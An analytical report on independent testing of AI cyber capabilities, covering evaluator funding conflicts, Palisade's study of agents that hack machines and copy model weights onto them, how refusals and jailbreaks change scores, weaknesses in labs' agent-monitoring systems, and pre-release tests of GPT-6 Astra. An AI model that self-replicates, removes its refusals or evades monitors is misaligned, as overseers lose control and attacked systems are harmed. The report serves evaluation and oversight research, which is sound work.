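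Even so, the funders overlap. Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation have supported both METR and the AI Safety Fund. People also move between the organisations. Ajeya Cotra helped with Coefficient Giving's second call while on its staff, and now works at METR. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and doesn't show that anyone behaved badly, but it means that reports from different organisations may be less independent of each other than they look.

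Coefficient bars its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list. It encourages staff who want to join a board to attend as observers instead, but allows board membership under certain conditions (Coefficient Giving).

Another worry is that the funders already believe AI is dangerous. In its call, Coefficient warned that capable agents might pursue their own objectives, and it asked for tests that could provide compelling evidence of a serious risk. Evaluators who want the next grant may be tempted to produce that evidence. In its defence, Coefficient also acknowledged wide disagreement among experts and asked for tests on which a low score would reliably mean poor performance in the real world, so the results could reassure people as well as alarm them.

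El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links with people and investors close to Anthropic. Some of METR's staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and some of its funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously. METR can reply that it takes no money from labs and that people who have built these models are among the few qualified to test them. That reply addresses the concern about payment better than the concern about a shared outlook, which funding rules can't remove.

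### The METR researcher who backed Lyptus

Becker supports Lyptus, which applies METR's time-horizon method to hacking. If METR staff choose who gets money to extend their method, they may favour people who like it over people who would find its faults.

The money was probably not Becker's own. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that regrantors had until then spent outside donors' money, and presents paying for grants themselves as a new option. His conflict of interest was therefore professional, since a successful study would make his employer's method more influential. He disclosed on Manifund that he worked at METR, asked for the proposal and chose it because of his colleagues' enthusiasm.

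The sums were also small, and a sceptic can rerun the analysis because Lyptus published its tasks and human time estimates. A critic of the method might still struggle to raise $73,000, the total of Peters's first two grants. A funder could correct this at little cost by paying someone outside METR's circle to look for weaknesses in the method, such as human time estimates that are too long.

Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* says Becker has since moved to Anthropic and lists him among the people Manifund would like to have again. If he became a regrantor while working there and gave Lyptus another grant, a lab employee would be choosing who tests his own company's models. METR's ban on gifts directed by lab employees would seem to rule out such a grant to METR, even if the money came from somebody else. Other small evaluators may want to adopt the same rule, since Google DeepMind's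 Neel Nanda was already a Manifund regrantor in 2025.

### Signs of bias in the results

Nobody appears to have systematically studied whether an evaluator's funding changes its results. The individual cases are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that evaluators simply find what their funders expect.

Specialists in AI safety chose to fund Lyptus, and the British government pays for the AI Security Institute. Lyptus estimated slightly slower progress than the institute did, whereas a wish to alarm people might have led it to report faster progress. However, the studies aren't similar enough for the difference to mean much.

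RAND's trial for the institute was inconclusive, which would not have suited a customer who wanted alarming findings, but RAND's retest with newer models was much more worrying.

METR has published unwelcome findings about companies that give it free tokens. In March 2026 it announced that a staff member had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and in October it reported similar problems at OpenAI (METR). Outsiders can't know whether METR has softened or dropped other findings, and the labs could withdraw the free access.

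Testers have exaggerated at least once, when Palisade's researchers claimed too much for crowdsourcing after their first hacking competition. But researchers often exaggerate the value of a method they have just tried, and nothing suggests that a funder encouraged Palisade to do so.

Funders' influence on which questions evaluators ask is much easier to show. Coefficient's second call was for tests relevant to global catastrophes, so a study of how AI helps small-time fraudsters would probably not have qualified. The only hacking grant in the table that mentions industrial control systems is the one to Nemesys, which came from the labs' fund rather than from Coefficient. If there are many tests of one danger and few of another, that may reflect the funders' priorities rather than which danger is greater.

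Two groups with different funders could check directly for bias in the results, and fairly cheaply, by testing the same models on Lyptus's public tasks with scoring rules and a token limit agreed in advance. If their scores differed widely, readers would have reason to examine both groups' methods.

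## How tests of released models relate to the labs' own tests

Outsiders with a released model, outsiders admitted before release and the lab itself test under very different conditions.

| | Outsiders with a released model | Outsiders admitted before release | The lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The public one | An unfinished or nearly final one | All of them, including any it never releases |
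| Safeguards | On, unless the model is downloadable | On or off, by agreement | On or off |
| Time | Until the lab withdraws the model | Days or weeks | Months, starting during training |
| Usage limits | The tester's budget and the limits on ordinary accounts | Set by the lab, sometimes shared with other testers | The lab's own computing capacity |
| Tasks | Any the tester can build or download | Often private ones | Public and private ones, some modelled on the lab's own systems |
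| View of the model's reasoning | Usually partial or none | By agreement | Full |
| Freedom to publish | The tester decides | By agreement | The lab decides |

Early access can make a model harder to test. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 for a limited period before its release. Their version lacked some of the planned safeguards, which helped them measure its ability, but it also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They adapted their software to compensate. Even so, o1 solved only 79% of the UK institute's "technical non-expert" tasks in at least one of ten attempts, while the best of the older models solved 90%. The faults may explain part of that gap. The two institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher, and that users would probably find ways to get better results from the model.

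### What outsiders have learned from released models

In 2025, Palisade's staff entered GPT-5 in three live hacking competitions. They either pasted the puzzles into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs*). The organisers had written new puzzles for the events, so GPT-5 couldn't have memorised the answers. At ASIS CTF, one of the hardest competitions of the year, it came 25th among the 368 teams that solved at least one puzzle. It came 49th of 474 in the second competition and 43rd of 518 in the third.

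GPT-5 solved only ten puzzles across the three events, so one or two more or fewer could have changed its rank considerably. It also had some human help: when ChatGPT gave a wrong answer, a person showed it the error message, and it corrected the mistake. The human teams may have used AI too, since Palisade's staff estimated that at least a quarter of the participants at another event did.

The comparison of speed is less reliable. GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5, took 35 minutes on a cryptography puzzle that only 32 teams solved. The median team took almost six hours, but that may include time spent on other puzzles.

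Reworr and colleagues claim that publicly available AI now beats 93% of "human experts". This overstates the result because the 368 teams included every team that solved at least one puzzle. They also list "controlling simulated power grid systems" among GPT-5's achievements. In that puzzle, GPT-5 wrote a program to keep the voltage of a simulated power supply close to a target. Only 36 of 474 teams managed this, so it was impressive engineering, but it is almost no evidence of whether GPT-5 could attack a power grid.

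Palisade's second study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), tested whether an agent could break into a computer and install a working AI model there. The researchers told each agent to attack a web application, find login details and use them to install the model. The downloadable Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' computers and can't reach their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

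The best-known result is that success rose from 6% to 81% between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, which came out nine months apart. The figures for each stage show where the improvement happened:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Got the Qwen weights onto it | Got the copy working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
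| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

Opus 4 broke in every time, so later models could not score higher on hacking. They improved at moving large files and setting up software on an unfamiliar machine. These skills matter for an agent that might spread by itself, but news reports that present the 81% as a hacking score are misleading.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could attack the next machine. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a computer in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. Such chains are unreliable. Excluding refusals, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs against the second target and 6% against the third.

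Outside experts mostly objected to the targets. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the outcome might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each application had one simple flaw and no defensive software. Each also stored login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. The agents also did not have to work out which machine to attack.

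The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts add that copying such large files would probably attract attention. But a copy can run only on a machine with powerful graphics processors, and the owners of such machines routinely move large models, which weakens this objection. The same requirement greatly reduces the number of possible targets.

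Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine. Palisade counted these runs as successes, although after the break-in they were closer to installing ordinary software than to self-copying. Palisade also built a public simulator that, according to The Decoder, shows what would happen if agents could hack and spread as well in the real world as they did in the tests. Its output isn't a reliable forecast because the test targets were so weak.

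Others can check these studies, an important advantage over most pre-release tests. Palisade published GPT-5's transcripts and the software for the self-copying experiment. Testing released models is also the right way to find out what ordinary customers can do, as RAND did in its follow-up with Claude Code.

### How safeguards change the scores

Palisade's 81% leaves out the runs in which the model refused. Counting refusals as failures lowers every score below, but some much more than others:

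| Model | Refusals | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 124 | 19% | 7% |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B are equally good by the first measure, but Qwen3.6-27B is well ahead by the second. Even the second measure may understate what an attacker could get from the models, because he or she can reword a refused request. Refusal rates also varied greatly between targets. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time on the first target, never in 114 runs on the second, and 78% of the time on the third.

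A rising refusal rate can also hide progress. In Air and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 refused in 6% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 33% and GPT-5.4 in 56%. A tester who recorded only the overall success rate might think that OpenAI's models were improving slowly and miss that they were also refusing more often.

This problem is likely to get worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards) much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. It could easily flag a nonprofit that sends hacking tasks all day, and the nonprofit's results would then describe a more restricted model than most customers have. A separate monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can intervene, so testers should record interrupted runs separately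 from failures.

Some abilities aren't available to ordinary customers. Before the release, OpenAI announced that it would offer Astra for advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers and then to users of Daybreak Blue, a programme meant to expand defensive use. A nonprofit outside these groups can test whether the public version's safeguards work, but it can't measure how dangerous Astra would be if somebody stole the weights or got past the safeguards.

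Testing the safeguards is still worthwhile, because the public version is the one most criminals will try first. In July 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic was developing a standard benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to measure how much harm a jailbreak could cause. If the companies publish it, outsiders could use it to test released models without special access.

A more basic limitation is that tests of released models come too late to influence the release. Palisade published its GPT-5 study and its Opus 4.6 results about three months after each model came out, and anyone with an account could use the models in the meantime.

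### Why downloadable models are different

Once testers download a model, no company can change the version halfway through a study, limit its use or interrupt a run. The model may still refuse tasks, as Qwen often did, but further training can remove refusals. Air and colleagues point out that criminals can remove them too, so a test without refusals is a realistic measure of the risk.

Small groups can afford to run some of these models. Qwen3.6-27B needs a single rented graphics processor, which costs $1 to $2 an hour. Others are far too big for one processor. Beam, from the US company Reflection, has 501 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), about 18 times as many as Qwen3.6-27B. A nonprofit could pay another company to run it, but would have to work within that company's limits.

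Tests of downloadable models can also show outsiders what the best closed models could do months earlier. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier, on AISI's short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models that had come out four months before it. In 2025, AISI had put the gap between downloadable and closed models at six to ten months.

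The gap may be longer for whole attacks, since Opus 4.5 got much further than V4-Pro on The Last Ones. AISI also cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If a gap of four to ten months applied to GPT-6 Astra, a downloadable equivalent would appear between January and July 2027, which would fit the forecast by the NCSC's Peter Haigh.

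Testing before release matters most for downloadable models, because nobody can recall them. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes an outside cyber evaluation that Irregular did before the release. Reworr and colleagues would go further and restrict the release of downloadable models. This might keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but it would also take away the models that small nonprofits can examine most thoroughly, including those in Palisade's own study.

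### How labs and outsiders use each other's tests

Labs use some tests built by others. To test Astra, OpenAI used four public hacking benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and stopped using CVE-Bench because its models had become too good at it. An outside team can therefore influence what a lab measures without having access to an unreleased model.

The lab may also improve the test. In SEC-Bench Pro, models look for flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. OpenAI found that the benchmark's marking program couldn't reliably detect whether an attack had used the intended flaw. AgentCyberRange describes a similar problem in other tests. OpenAI added a second AI agent to check each result and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainers.

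A lab can also explain when one of its own scores may overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI warns that the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

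A model can also score 100% without succeeding on every attempt, because ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely. A model with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt would get full credit 97% of the time.

Outsiders use the labs' figures too. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows that the best scores on Stanford's Cybench puzzles rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Many of these scores come from the labs' system cards, and some cover only part of the benchmark, so Irregular also tested publicly available models on its own private tasks. The success rate on the hard tasks was close to zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn. This is good evidence that the rise on Cybench wasn't only due to memorisation, although Irregular attributes its own result partly to better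 scaffolds.

### GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tests and Irregular's

OpenAI hired Irregular to test Astra before release, and the two companies' results seem to conflict. OpenAI's staff reported that Astra had broken into well-protected software, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

| | OpenAI's expert-led tests | Irregular's FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | A web browser and an operating system | 226 challenges on real software and hardware |
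| Internet access | Yes | No |
| Computing | Up to 64 subagents | Not stated |
| Time | 12 hours for the operating system, 41 for the browser | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Not stated |
| Result | Working attacks on both | 86 challenges solved, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are extra agents that work on parts of a problem at the same time. This let it try many ideas at once and keep the ones that worked. Irregular would have struggled to offer 12 hours on every challenge, because running all 226 one after another would take 113 days.

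Internet access may also have helped, because Astra could look up documentation and earlier research. OpenAI's experts weren't allowed to give it ideas, but they did intervene once. Astra had taken 29 hours to attack a version of the browser that lacked some of the public version's protections. When the experts noticed this, they asked it to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours.

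The two companies also set different goals. In one of Irregular's browser challenges, the browser's sandbox, which keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer, was off. Astra ran its own code inside the browser, but a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get out of the sandbox. In OpenAI's test, Astra did get out of the sandbox.

Safeguards probably don't explain the difference. The public version refuses harmful hacking requests, so Irregular presumably tested a version with the reduced safeguards that OpenAI allows in some outside cyber tests.

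Irregular's test is better for comparing models because it covered many targets and ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same ones. OpenAI's test better shows how far Astra can get with generous resources, but OpenAI describes only two targets and doesn't say how many attempts it made or whether Astra failed on other targets. OpenAI also withholds the products' names to protect users, so outsiders can't repeat the work.

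Irregular's results by difficulty contain a surprise:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better at each harder level until the last. Irregular evidently predicts poorly which challenges will be hard for models. There were only seven elite challenges, so Astra's failure on them is weak evidence of a firm limit.

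OpenAI's own benchmarks concentrate on finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Irregular also tested whether Astra could avoid detection. Astra did so 52% of the time, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. This is the most reassuring result for defenders, because Astra hardly improved at hiding although it had become much better at breaking in.

OpenAI classified Astra as "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can attack many hardened real-world systems through unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI was extrapolating from two pieces of software to "many" systems, but I think it was right to err on the side of caution. Astra's later success on Zero Energy supports the classification.

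The lab's own tests of Astra were more alarming than those of the outsiders it hired, although people often worry that a lab will play down the dangers of its own product. Someone who had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have concluded that Astra wasn't yet at the Critical level.

### The access complaints of July 2026

Irregular had unusually good access. Other testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks. Shared connections with low usage limits made the shortage of testing time worse.

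Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said these problems arise because labs give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on a lab's "good side". A tester can have a conflict of interest even if it refuses the lab's money, because the lab can decline to invite it back.

Labs have reason for caution after the incidents at AISI and Irregular, because each additional tester with an unrestricted model is another place where one could reach real systems. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent testing while making it safer. It later promised to give outside testers a set of recommended security controls for higher-risk work (OpenAI).

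Such controls are sensible, but they may exclude small groups that can't afford them. Coefficient Giving had warned in its second call for proposals that outside evaluators already had limited access to models and that tighter security would make access harder to get. It offered to fund technical and legal arrangements that would let outsiders test models securely. For example, a lab could run a nonprofit's tasks on its own isolated computers and give the nonprofit the full transcripts.

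Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants outsiders to start testing models during training, because a model can do harm before its release. The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument, since it happened in one of OpenAI's internal tests. More days of outside testing just before release would not have prevented it. Earlier access would also let outsiders report problems while the lab could still change the model easily.

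### Embedded evaluators, audits and classified tests

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could avoid the limits on time and usage and test versions that the public never sees. At OpenAI, for example, they could have repeated the browser attack several times and reported the failures as well as the successes.

The evaluators would still depend on the lab's goodwill if the lab could end the arrangement at any time. A strong agreement would let them choose their own tasks, switch safeguards off and publish their conclusions after a set period for fixing flaws. It would also require the lab to publicly explain any decision to end their access. Without such terms, embedded evaluators could end up reporting much less than outsiders despite knowing more.

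Audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 are another possible remedy, because labs can withdraw voluntary access more easily than they can avoid a legal duty. But an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own written procedures might never run the model. To replace voluntary access, a law would have to entitle auditors to test the model itself, with enough time and computing power to do it properly.

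US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for measuring what the most advanced models can do, according to Axios. At the time, leading labs were objecting to the government's existing tests, which were largely improvised. With a fixed process, the labs would know in advance what to expect.

Classified tasks are unlikely to end up in training data, and the government can base them on attack methods and infrastructure weaknesses that no nonprofit should publish. But the public would have to take the results on trust. Nonprofits could partially check them by running public tasks on the same models after release. If the government called a model harmless and a small group then used it to take over a hardened network, the government would have to explain why its finding was different.
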